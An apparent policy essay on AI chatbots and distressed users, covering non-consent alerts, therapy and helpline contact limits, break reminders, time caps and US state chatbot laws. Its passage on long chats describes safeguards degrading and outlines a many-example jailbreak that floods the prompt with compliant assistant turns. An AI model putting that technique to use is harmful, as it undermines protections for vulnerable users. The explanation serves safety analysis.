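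Alerting others without a person's consent can save lives, but fear of alerts can also keep people from talking. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people would tell an assistant they intend to die if it never sent such alerts. Talking and voluntary help would save 10 of them, and alerts would save 5 more if everyone still spoke up. If fear of alerts keeps a third of them silent, the service saves only two thirds of the 15, which is 10, so the alerts gain nothing. The alerts save lives overall only if they silence less than a third, and beyond that they lead to more deaths than they prevent. This assumes that the people who go silent are typical, but those with the most to fear from an alert might also be those who most need to talk.

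The trade-off is better when alerts are rare and predictable. An alert without consent seems most defensible when the person has begun an attempt, or has said they will act very soon and has the means, and when they have turned down every less intrusive option or stopped replying. The company also needs to know where the person is, because an alert that doesn't get help to them frightens other users without protecting this one. Passive suicidal thoughts or a refusal to call a hotline shouldn't be enough. In an open letter, Whiteside's coalition urged AI companies to have chatbots consistently redirect people towards human help, but also to avoid carceral responses such as police involvement.

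Who gets the alert also matters. Alerting the parents would bring about what some of the German chat users feared most, which was their parents finding out. It would still be right for some of these users, but it could make things worse for someone whose parents are part of the danger. A contact the user chose in advance is therefore a better first recipient than the police, provided the contact can respond in time.

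Users should know the rules before they confide. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 47.5% reported that an AI had promised them confidentiality, and 69.9% of those who had experienced this and answered the question thought an AI should make that promise. The promise is false if the company's staff can read the conversation and alert someone. Participants also valued honesty about uncertainty and limitations more than emotional warmth.

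If the person has pills within reach and plans to overdose tonight, the assistant should say plainly that it is worried enough to bring in a human, and offer them a choice of whom. If they refuse everyone, a human reviewer should decide whether to alert someone anyway, while the assistant keeps talking with them. If they put the pills out of reach and agree to text a friend in the morning, the danger is probably lower, and alerting someone against their will would be much harder to justify.

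## Why therapists and helplines limit time and contact

Most human services for people in distress limit contact, even with people who are in no danger. A therapist stops after 50 minutes, an insurer pays for 12 sessions, and a helpline may ask someone who calls six times a day to call once. Such limits can protect the helper, share out scarce time or benefit the client. An assistant doesn't get tired or keep anyone else waiting, so only the benefit to the client is a direct reason for it to adopt the same limits. This distinction matters most for Case A, who talks about a breakup for two hours every night.

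### The length of a session

Therapists call the fixed arrangements of therapy the *therapeutic frame*. These include the same hour each week, the same room, an agreed fee, and roles in which the client talks about their life and the therapist mostly doesn't. The psychoanalyst Marion Milner compared this to the frame of a painting, which separates the picture from the wall around it. A client can say things in therapy they would never say over dinner, partly because they know when the conversation will stop and that it won't continue anywhere else.

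A fixed finishing time gives the therapist a few minutes to write notes and recover, and it lets the clinic book the next client. It may also help clients. Some find it easier to start on a painful subject if they know they only have to bear it for 50 minutes, and therapists often describe clients who mention the most important thing just as they are leaving. But the evidence for these benefits is mostly anecdotal, and the trials only test whether one fixed length works better than another.

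The most direct trials concern prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in which the client repeatedly describes the traumatic memory aloud until it becomes less frightening. Standard sessions last 90 minutes, to give the fear time to subside before the client leaves. Nacasch, Huppert and colleagues (2015), in *Are 60-Minute Prolonged Exposure Sessions With 20-Minute Imaginal Exposure to Traumatic Memories*, randomly assigned 39 veterans to sessions of 90 minutes, with 40 spent on the memory, or 60 minutes, with 20 spent on it. They tested whether the shorter sessions were *noninferior*, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin of 7 points on a symptom interview. The shorter sessions narrowly met this criterion, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 6.00 points after treatment and 6.77 six months later. Distress fell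 less within and between the shorter sessions, but this apparently made little difference to recovery.

A larger trial had the same result. Foa and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficacy of 90-Min Versus 60-Min Sessions of Prolonged Exposure for PTSD*, randomly assigned 160 active-duty military personnel to 8 to 15 sessions of either 60 or 90 minutes. The 60-minute sessions were noninferior after treatment and at three and six months. The trial was run because most clinics schedule and bill by the hour. Its results support keeping that limit, which exists for the clinic's convenience, because clients lose little by it.

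However, *Efficacy of Eye-Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing for Patients with Posttraumatic-Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis of a different trauma therapy, found larger reductions in anxiety and depression with sessions longer than 60 minutes. This result comes from comparing separate trials, and those with longer sessions may have differed in other ways.

Clients don't seem to need a week between sessions either. *Massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD in military personnel* compared ten sessions over two weeks with ten weekly sessions, among 138 Australian military members and veterans. A year after treatment began, the two-week version was noninferior to the weekly one. For depression, the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a clinical guideline, reports better outcomes from two sessions a week than from one. So Case A's daily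 conversations aren't a problem in themselves. But unlike Case A, the people in these trials had a specific task in each session, and none of the trials compared one hour of unstructured talk with two hours.

### The number of sessions

Health systems and insurers often cap the number of therapy sessions, mostly to save money. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* (De Geest and Meganck, 2019) describes a survey in which four out of five US psychologists in independent practice said such caps interfered with their treatment. Two models of how therapy works imply different effects of a cap on clients.

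The older one is the *dose-response model*, which treats a session like a dose of a drug. *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies* (Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett, 2019) traces it to Howard, Kopta, Krause and Orlinsky, who in 1986 pooled 2,431 cases from 15 studies. About 50% of patients had measurably improved by session 8, and about 75% by session 26. The share of improved patients therefore rose by an average of about 6 percentage points per session over the first eight sessions, and about 1.4 per session over the next 18.

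In Howard's model, improvement depends on the logarithm of the number of sessions, that is, on how many times that number doubles. A curve of this type drawn through the two published points implies that about 65% of patients improve measurably by 16 sessions and 86% by 52. A second half-year of weekly therapy would then help about 11 more people in 100. An insurer might conclude that 26 sessions are enough, but the same curve implies that a cap of eight would leave half of the patients without measurable improvement.

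The rival *good-enough-level model* is based on the observation that a group's curve may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose 100 clients all improve at a steady pace and leave once they feel well enough, which takes 6 sessions for 50 of them, 20 for another 25, and 40 for the remaining 25. The share who have recovered reaches 50% by session 6, but doesn't reach 75% until session 20 or 100% until session 40. The curve flattens even though nobody's progress slowed down. In this model, people stay in therapy for as long as their rate of improvement requires, whereas in the dose-response model the length of therapy determines how much they improve.

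Suppose the clinic stops everyone at session 10. If each person's improvement flattens out early, as the dose-response model assumes, most clients lose a little. But in the example, 50 clients lose nothing, 25 leave with half the improvement they would have made, and 25 leave with a quarter of it. A uniform cap then does the most harm to the people with the hardest problems.

There is decent evidence that clients leave when they are well enough. Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, looked at 1,472 clients who started therapy with clinical levels of distress. Of those who attended one session, 88% recovered, compared with 62% of those who attended 12. People with milder problems probably finished sooner, which would explain the difference without therapy having made people worse. Many people who stop coming never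 fill in the final questionnaire, so the 88% is not the success rate of a single session.

In *Tyranny of Time*, Shedler and Gnaulati (2020) argue against short limits, using data that show the opposite pattern. In a *Consumer Reports* survey of more than 4,000 people who had sought help, meaningful change began at about six months, and those who stayed for two years reported more improvement than those who stayed for one. But people tend to leave therapy that isn't helping, so those who stayed longer may be the ones who already felt it was working. Both patterns come from clients who largely chose how long to continue, so neither can show what another ten sessions would do for a given person.

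*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) pooled studies of treatment length and found no overall association with outcome, though the estimate was very uncertain (a correlation of −0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to 0.36). People in longer treatments started with somewhat worse symptoms and improved more slowly, as the good-enough-level model predicts. Most people still improved within the range that dose-response studies suggest, which Robinson and colleagues put at 4 to 26 sessions, depending on the setting and the patients. Bone and colleagues recommend adjusting treatment length to the client within limits like these.

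Practice follows neither model very closely. *The psychotherapy dose-response effect and its implications for treatment delivery services* (2002) estimated that it takes 13 to 18 sessions for half of patients to improve, but the more than 6,000 patients in a national database received fewer than five on average.

### What happens when researchers fix the length

Randomly assigning clients to different lengths of therapy avoids the problem that clients choose when to leave. Barkham, Rees and colleagues (1996), in *Dose-effect relations in time-limited psychotherapy for depression*, analysed 212 depressed clients whom researchers had assigned to 8 or 16 sessions, and found that different components of depression responded at different rates. De Geest and Meganck describe two trials that made the same comparison, one in Sheffield and one in the Netherlands. In both, clients finishing after eight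 sessions had fewer symptoms at that point than clients halfway through sixteen, though the Dutch difference was small. A deadline may make client and therapist work faster, or it may just change how clients fill in questionnaires, since they tend to emphasise distress at the start of therapy and progress at the end.

The faster improvement didn't extend to how clients got on with other people. In the Dutch trial, 40% had improved in this by the end of 16 sessions, compared with 18% after eight. About 43% of clients across both lengths thought they'd had too few sessions. Case A's trouble is partly with other people, which is a reason not to expect a short limit to solve it.

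Juul, Jakobsen and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders*, found only 19 randomized trials comparing shorter and longer versions of the same therapy, all at high risk of bias. Three had enough participants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation on at least some outcomes.

| Therapy | Shorter version | Longer version | Result |
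|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical behaviour therapy for borderline personality disorder | 6 months | 12 months | No evidence of a difference in symptoms, functioning or quality of life |
| Psychodynamic therapy for mood or anxiety disorders | 20 weeks | 3 years | No evidence of a difference in symptoms or functioning |
| Online cognitive behavioural therapy for depression or anxiety | 8 or 12 weeks | The same, plus three booster sessions | Better symptoms and functioning with boosters |

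The psychodynamic result is surprising, and smaller differences could still exist. The online trial is the closest to a chatbot, and its result favours a few planned contacts after the main course of treatment over ending with no further contact.

James Mann, an American psychiatrist, made the time limit part of the treatment. He offered 12 sessions and set the date of the last one at the start. He thought a fixed end gave patients structure and motivation, and brought up their feelings about separation while there was still time to work on them. Shefler, Dasberg and Ben-Shakhar (1995), in *A Randomized Controlled Outcome and Follow-Up Study of Mann's Time-Limited Psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 33 patients to start this therapy immediately or after three months. The treated patients improved by about one standard deviation more than those still waiting, and the gains lasted for at least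 a year. This is good evidence that the therapy works better than waiting, but the study didn't compare it with an open-ended version, which might have done just as well.

Mann also advised against his method for people with severe depression or borderline personality disorder, and De Geest and Meganck say it may not suit people with strong dependency needs either. In one case they describe, a client seemed to experience the time limit as abandonment and reacted by belittling the therapist, who eventually suggested long-term therapy instead. Developers would most want to limit use by people who have come to depend on an assistant, but this is one of the groups for whom the evidence on limits is weakest.

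Very few trials compare a fixed number of sessions with open-ended therapy. *Manualized Supportive-Expressive Psychotherapy Versus Nonmanualized Community-Delivered Psychodynamic Therapy* (2005) randomly assigned 156 people with personality disorders to 40 sessions of supportive-expressive therapy or to ordinary community treatment. Between the end of treatment and the follow-up, the 40-session group averaged 1.5 further sessions and the community group 6.9, so the people given a fixed ending did not go on to use more therapy than the others. But the therapies also differed in method, so this difference can't be attributed to the session limit. Differences in dropout can't be attributed to the limit either. One meta-analysis that De Geest and Meganck cite found that 17.8% of clients dropped out of time-limited treatments and 29% out of open-ended ones, but the time-limited treatments were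 often studied in trials that had excluded the most difficult patients.

Open-ended therapy doesn't seem to be harmful in general. In *Effectiveness of Open-Ended Psychotherapy Under Clinically Representative Conditions*, Nordmo, Sønderland and colleagues (2020) followed 370 patients, about half of whom had a personality disorder. Of those with conditions such as depression or anxiety, 58% recovered, and fewer than 3% of all patients got worse. The study had no comparison group, and the therapists were trained to notice when a patient was stuck. Still, if open-ended therapy usually made people dependent and unwell, we would expect worse results.

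### Contact between sessions

Most therapists discourage calls between sessions, but dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) encourages them. Marsha Linehan developed DBT for people who were often suicidal or self-harmed, many of them with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense emotions and unstable relationships. Clients learn skills for getting through a crisis, such as holding something very cold until an urge passes, and can phone their therapist for help using them. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* explains that many of these clients find it hard to ask for help directly, and that self-harm can become their way of asking. The therapist therefore wants them to call before they hurt themselves.

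DBT's *24-hour rule* is meant to avoid reinforcing self-harm with extra contact. A client can call her therapist for coaching before she harms herself, but not for 24 hours afterwards. Any session already booked goes ahead, and the rule doesn't stop anyone from getting medical help or responding to a danger to life. Without the rule, if a warm half-hour call follows every time a client cuts herself and nothing follows an ordinary bad evening, she may learn, without intending to, that cutting gets her a call with her therapist.

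The argument holds only if the therapist's attention keeps the self-harm going. For people who self-harm to cope with a feeling, the relief comes whether or not anyone answers the phone, so the rule takes away support but leaves the reward in place. It also gives clients a reason to hide self-harm, just as fear of the police gives suicidal callers a reason to hide a plan. DBT therapists can limit both problems by explaining the rule at the start, getting the client's agreement, and seeing the client every week.

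Hardly any studies have tested these limits directly. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology*, a review of DBT at a distance, found no randomized trials of what phone coaching adds to the therapy, so the 24-hour rule has no support from randomized trials either. In one study it describes, clients who had more contact between sessions were more satisfied, stayed in treatment longer and had a larger decrease in psychosocial problems. The extra contact may not have caused these results, because committed clients may both call more and do better.

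DBT therapists also set personal limits, such as no calls after ten at night, and DBT teaches them to say honestly that these limits are their own and not for the client's good. In the same study, breaches of these limits were not associated with any outcome. That fits the idea that the limits protect therapists, who may need the protection. According to *Evaluating the national multisite implementation of dialectical behaviour therapy*, therapists in a public health service that normally ran from nine to five were apprehensive about phone coaching, partly because they would be responsible for a client outside working hours.

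The calls tend to be few and short. The review cites one study in which therapists received an average of 2.55 calls a month, and another, of people with eating disorders, in which calls lasted an average of six minutes. Combining these figures, which come from different groups of clients, gives about 15 minutes a month. Case A talks to the assistant for about 60 hours a month. Coaching calls stay short mainly because of their purpose. The therapist asks what the client has tried, helps them choose what to try next, and leaves them to do it. An assistant could take the same approach without setting a time limit.

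The 24-hour rule would be much riskier to borrow. A DBT client who can't call for a day still has a therapist who knows them and will see them that week. Someone who tells an assistant at midnight that they have just cut themselves may have told nobody else, and may need to hear that the wound requires stitches. It would be safer for the assistant to be just as attentive on an ordinary bad evening as after a disclosure of self-harm, so that people don't have to hurt themselves to be taken seriously.

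### Calls to a helpline

Helplines mostly expect people to ring once or a few times, but some ring every day for years. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) brings together several studies of such callers to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline. In one, Spittal and colleagues analysed 411,725 calls from 98,174 callers between December 2011 and May 2013. They defined a frequent caller as anyone who averaged at least two calls every three days over any period longer than a week. Only 3% of callers met this definition, but they made 60% of the calls, averaging about 95 each, compared with fewer than two for everyone else. Case A's nightly chats would easily meet the same definition.

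This is a serious problem for a helpline because its capacity is limited. Lifeline answered 735,000 of the 884,000 crisis calls it received in 2014. If frequent callers still made 60% of the answered calls that year, cutting their calls by a third would have let Lifeline answer nearly all of the 149,000 calls it missed, assuming that the calls were equally long and came at the same times. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* reports that high call volumes are also a major cause of staff burnout in crisis services. Neither limited capacity nor burnout applies to software, so the 60% figure alone doesn't justify limiting Case A.

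Frequent helpline callers were more likely than other callers to have suicidal thoughts, to self-harm and to have mental health problems, and many were already using other services. In a survey at two Lifeline centres, 69 people said they called at least 20 times a month. When asked what had prompted that day's call, 86% said they regularly rang to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. An assistant that treated heavy use as mere habit would therefore be wrong about many people.

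Habit does play a part, though. Researchers interviewed 19 frequent callers and distinguished three groups: people who called out of habit and couldn't resist the urge, people who needed support with constant stress, and people who called when something upset them. They kept calling partly because access was unrestricted and anonymous. Pirkis and colleagues conclude that the usual helpline model reinforces frequent calling without meeting the need behind it. A counsellor who has never spoken to the caller can offer comfort but can't notice that a plan made last week has failed.

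A few older studies tested limiting the number or length of calls, or giving the caller one regular counsellor. These measures showed promise in reducing calls and, to a lesser extent, suicidal thoughts and behaviour. But the research on frequent callers that Pirkis and colleagues reviewed was mostly old and often used small or unrepresentative samples. A drop in calls is also hard to interpret, because the caller may have got better, given up, or switched to a different helpline.

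Pirkis and colleagues propose *planned contact* instead. A frequent caller who opts in gets a specially trained counsellor, and the two agree on goals, call times and what to do in an emergency. At each call, the counsellor asks how things have gone since the last one and steers the conversation away from repeating earlier discussions. The calls might start daily, then become weekly and later monthly. In an acute crisis, the caller can still use the ordinary line at any time. The researchers hadn't tested the model, and they recommended a randomized trial because it could backfire, for example if people used the new service in addition to the old one.

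### How much of this applies to software

None of these studies compared limited with unlimited conversation with an assistant, so they can't show that two hours a night is too long or that a cap would help. The limits in these studies also came with other support. A therapy client who stops after 50 minutes has a plan for the week, another appointment, and a therapist who will extend the session if the client is suddenly in danger. Professional rules also restrict how a therapist can end treatment. A cap in an app ends the conversation without providing any of this, and the user can open another chatbot right away.

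The length of the gap between sessions may also matter less than what happens during it. A client who argues with her brother on Wednesday has something new to discuss on Friday. A limit could help Case A if they stopped chatting at nine and rang a friend, but it probably wouldn't if they spent the time alone rereading old messages from the ex.

Planned contact is untested but seems the most promising idea to borrow, because it is meant to help the person need less contact and always lets them get in touch during a crisis. The assistant could ask Case A what they would like to change in the next two weeks, suggest talking every other night, and begin the next chat by asking whether they rang the friend they had mentioned. If Case A is getting better, the good-enough-level research suggests letting them decide when they have had enough. If nothing has changed after two weeks, more of the same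 conversation is unlikely to be what they need, and the assistant should say so and suggest a counsellor. The developer should also be as honest as a DBT therapist about whose limit it is, and shouldn't explain a message cap in terms of the user's wellbeing if it exists to save computing power.

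## Break reminders, time caps and very long chats

Some limits on chatbots exist because of the software rather than the user. Microsoft once allowed only five exchanges per chat because its model behaved strangely in longer ones, and OpenAI has since admitted a related problem with ChatGPT. Whatever the reason for a limit, its type matters a lot to a distressed person, because users can dismiss some limits with one tap, while others end the conversation.

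### Five kinds of limit

A **break reminder** suggests stopping but leaves the decision to the user. ChatGPT began showing these reminders in August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up with a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, one labelled "Keep chatting".

A **time cap** closes the service after a set number of minutes. In October 2025 Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, announced a cap of two hours a day for users under 18. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to lower the cap over the following weeks and to end open-ended chats for minors by 25 November.

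A **turn cap** counts messages instead of minutes. In February 2023, testers of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot published long conversations in which it became hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft then capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions can confuse the model, and that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported that Microsoft raised the session cap to six turns within days. Five turns may be enough for a simple search, but they would cut off someone talking about a divorce near the start of the conversation.

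Bing users who reached the cap could click a broom icon to clear the conversation and keep chatting. In a **fresh start** like this, the person doesn't have to wait, but they may have to explain everything again because the model no longer has the earlier messages.

A **closed topic** blocks one subject and leaves the rest open. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes changes that Character.AI made in October 2024 to stop minors from having sexual dialogues with its characters. Some state laws also encourage closed topics. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that California, Oregon and Washington exempt video game chatbots from their companion chatbot rules only if the bots stay off subjects such as mental health and self-harm. If a player told an exempt bot that they wanted to die, the bot wouldn't discuss it, and these laws wouldn't require the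 game to offer a crisis line.

### Why safeguards can weaken in a long chat

In August 2025, three weeks after introducing break reminders, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. This concern applies to every user, however well they are. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT suggests a crisis line at the first mention of suicidal intent, but much later in the same chat gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

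OpenAI didn't explain the cause in detail, but the way language models work suggests several. A model writes each reply by processing the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, then continuing that text. The instructions make up much of the text at the start, but after 300 messages nearly all of it is conversation, and models tend to continue the patterns they find there. If the assistant has been warm and agreeable for three hours, a sudden refusal would break the pattern. One known attack exploits this tendency by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and it works better with more examples.

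Training may also contribute, because a model that learns safe behaviour mostly from short exchanges may not fully maintain it in long ones. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a very long chat the software may drop or condense the oldest messages, including the one in which the person mentioned wanting to die. It's unclear how much each cause contributes.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced new training for long conversations and, separately, *safety summaries* for risks that span several chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Suppose someone writes on Monday that they can't go on, then asks in a new chat on Thursday how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. Thursday's question alone could have come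 from a careful parent, but with a note about Monday's chat, ChatGPT can respond to the possible danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them as a general memory.

The company tested these changes on simulated high-risk conversations that it had designed to be difficult:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% improvement |
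| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 30% to 45%, in which case most responses would still be unsafe. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal when they aren't, or to miss that they are.

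Newer models probably still have the problem to some extent. OpenAI called recognising risks that only become clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge", though it has released newer models since then. The September 2026 audit of 17 chatbots partly tested this, and some models brought up outside help again after a change of subject far more often than others. But the user in that audit sent at most 21 messages, and Case A could easily send more than a hundred in two hours.

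Safeguards can weaken in very long chats, which is a good reason to limit how much conversation the model has to process, but little reason to limit how long the person can talk. A developer could clear the earlier conversation from the model's context every hour or so and replace it with a short note about any risk, while the user carries on in the same window. This would need testing, since the note could leave out something important.

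### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law on companion chatbots with protections specific to minors. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing chat to take a break and that it isn't human. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define "continuing", so it's unclear how long a pause restarts the three hours. The reminder will also reach few people. According to OpenAI, less than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch.

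By the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often eleven of them require a reminder that the chatbot is an AI:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No fixed interval | Every 3 hours |
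| Connecticut, Washington | Every 3 hours | Every hour |

Oregon's reminder for minors mentions a break, but Washington's hourly reminder only repeats that the chatbot isn't human. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also goes further on a problem like Case B's. It requires operators to have a protocol for further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The protocol must draw on clinical best practice, but the law doesn't define the intervention.

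Other governments are considering or using similar intervals. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill that would require a break reminder for minors after three hours. JCOTS suggests one every two hours for users of all ages, and China's rules for human-like AI services also use a two-hour interval.

Adam's Law (SB 1119), which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, moves from reminders to time caps. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law limits children by default to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, and nobody can change them if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's. Operators must also turn off push notifications by default and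 take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

The law also turns off memory of past conversations by default, except for information needed to keep the child safe, which seems to leave room for safety summaries. For users aged 16 and over, it allows memory by default only with controls against "degradation" of the safety measures, the problem OpenAI described in 2025. It mentions limits on conversations with many turns as one possible control.

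The caps could also affect adults. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that operators must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, so an adult whose age the company hasn't determined could have the same two-hour limit. They also consider the definition of a companion chatbot broad enough to cover some general-purpose assistants.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's rules for minors, but most of the new duties don't begin until 1 July. California will therefore apparently have no break reminder requirement for the first half of 2027.

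### Does a time cap help?

A time cap for the user's own good depends on four premises:

1. Long sessions harm people.
2. The cap shortens the time they spend with chatbots.
3. They spend the freed time on something better.
4. The cap doesn't cut them off at the worst moment.

Heavy chatbot use and poor wellbeing tend to go together, but the evidence that heavy use causes harm is weak. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, cites a survey of 404 people in which longer typical sessions were linked to loneliness through problematic use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively. Both surveys measured everything at one time, so lonely people may have had more reason to keep chatting. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study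 finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four countries, which suggests that loneliness leads to chatbot use and that the use may add to the loneliness.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, people who used the platform more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and through this continued use had slightly lower wellbeing about a year later. The association was 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity, too small to notice in one person. Apart from this link through continued use, earlier use had no detectable link with later wellbeing. A few users can still be seriously harmed when the average is this small, but then a cap for everyone would mostly restrict people it doesn't help.

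A cap might still prevent a habit from forming. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively at first later used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Each additional standard deviation of initial intensity was also associated with nearly double the odds of still using the platform at follow-up. But the heavier users may have liked chatbots more from the beginning, and a cap wouldn't change that.

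**A cap probably shortens the time people spend with a chatbot**, at least on the service that sets it, and by more than a reminder does. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review of tools against smartphone overuse, which found that strong lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users. It also describes a field experiment with One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before another app opens and lets them change their mind. Over six weeks, 280 participants opened the chosen apps 57% less. But people install One Sec to control their own habits, and a pause before opening an app is different from an interruption during a conversation about a death.

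The evidence on reminders inside chatbots is much thinner. OpenAI reports that nearly half of teenagers paused or left soon after a break reminder, but the figure has no comparison group. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings shown during AI chats about possible problems with the replies. Every participant had the period without warnings first, so any change in behaviour could have come from growing used to the chatbot or losing interest. The study recommends controls over how often warnings appear and fewer redundant ones, and it leaves open whether people keep paying attention once the novelty wears off. A message that appears at the same point every night seems particularly easy to ignore.

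People can also get around a cap. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that young people could still get into Character.AI by giving a false age, and mentions teenagers who used it for up to seven hours a day. Adam's Law should make lying about one's age harder, because California's proposed rules for checking age don't accept a user's own statement. But its daily cap only counts time on one operator's chatbots, so a teenager who has used up two hours on one company's chatbot can open another's.

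**Whether people spend the freed time on something better** depends on what else they have. The trial that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants did find slightly less loneliness, but most of its participants had used AI for practical tasks, and all of them had agreed to stop. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that software had classified as relevant to teenagers. Some users experienced sudden age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope, and wanted alternatives and time to adjust. People who are upset about a restriction are more likely to post about it, so the study can't show how common this reaction was, but it does show that losing access to a chatbot doesn't automatically lead to more time with friends.

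Character.AI's gradual reduction was better than an overnight ban in this respect, but it gave teenagers less than a month. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every day for a year may need longer to find another person to talk to.

The assumption most likely to be false is that a daily cap doesn't cut people off at the worst moment. In *All the Lonely People* (Garofalo and Vecchione, 2025), participants who were asked when they turned to chatbots for companionship or emotional support kept answering "When I'm alone", and some described talking to them late at night. Someone who normally chats for 20 minutes will reach a two-hour limit only on an exceptional night, and for many people that will be an unusually bad one. A therapist can extend a session that is about to end at a bad moment, but an automatic timer ends the chat regardless of what the person has just written.

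Adam's Law has no exception to its caps for a child in distress, but it does require a referral to a crisis service. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the law also requires either an alert to a linked parent or an easy way to connect directly to a crisis line. Those duties would help a child who has made the danger clear, but a child who was still finding the courage to say so when the hour ran out might get only a notice that the session was over.

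### When a reminder can hurt

A reminder avoids much of this problem because it lets the person continue, but its wording could still do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human. They think such a message could worsen the distress of someone who turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, but may do less harm in a less emotional conversation (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. They also worry that people may disclose more intimate things when reminded that the listener is artificial, without the confidentiality a doctor or lawyer would give them (WUWM, 2026).

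That paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, and one death can't show that reminders are dangerous. But many users already know they are talking to an AI, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing a companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, grief or distress. Ursula Whiteside's advice that chatbots should keep repeating that they are machines seems to conflict with this. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Whiteside wants the message to direct people towards someone. If a person is talking about having no friends, a chatbot that says only "You are talking to an AI" reminds them of what they lack. It could instead say "I'm an AI, so I can't come round. Could your cousin?", which gives them something to do about it.

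Developers could test these messages by randomly assigning users to get a break reminder, a reminder that the assistant isn't human, a suggestion to contact a particular person, or no message. They could then ask users about their mood that evening and their contact with other people over the following week. Measuring only whether users left the chat wouldn't be enough, since someone may leave because the message hurt them.

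### Case A, and someone cut off at 3 a.m.

If Case A is an adult, a three-hour reminder would never appear during the nightly two hours of chat. A two-hour daily cap wouldn't reduce that time either, because Case A already stays within it. A one-hour session limit would at least create a break in the middle, but Case A could spend it waiting for the next session.

Case A would reach a cap low enough to shorten their chats every night, so it would be unlikely to interrupt an unusual crisis, but it's doubtful that they would spend the freed hour with the friends. Letting Case A choose the limit would be more promising. The assistant could ask at the start of the evening when they want to stop, and ten minutes before that time suggest messaging one of the friends. If Case A reopens the app at midnight, the app could show a short wait like One Sec's, which Case A could switch off. The assistant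 would need to remember the plan from one night to the next. Safety summaries only cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would have to ask Case A's permission to keep a separate note.

Suppose someone reaches an assistant's two-hour cap at 3 a.m., just after admitting how bad things have become. Their friends are asleep, and they may think they were cut off because of what they said. The developer should let this conversation continue, even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide. If the developer made exceptions only for suicidal thoughts, people could learn that they have to sound suicidal to keep talking, much as extra contact after self-harm can reward the behavior. Some users would exaggerate their distress to get more time, but the only harm would usually be a longer chat.

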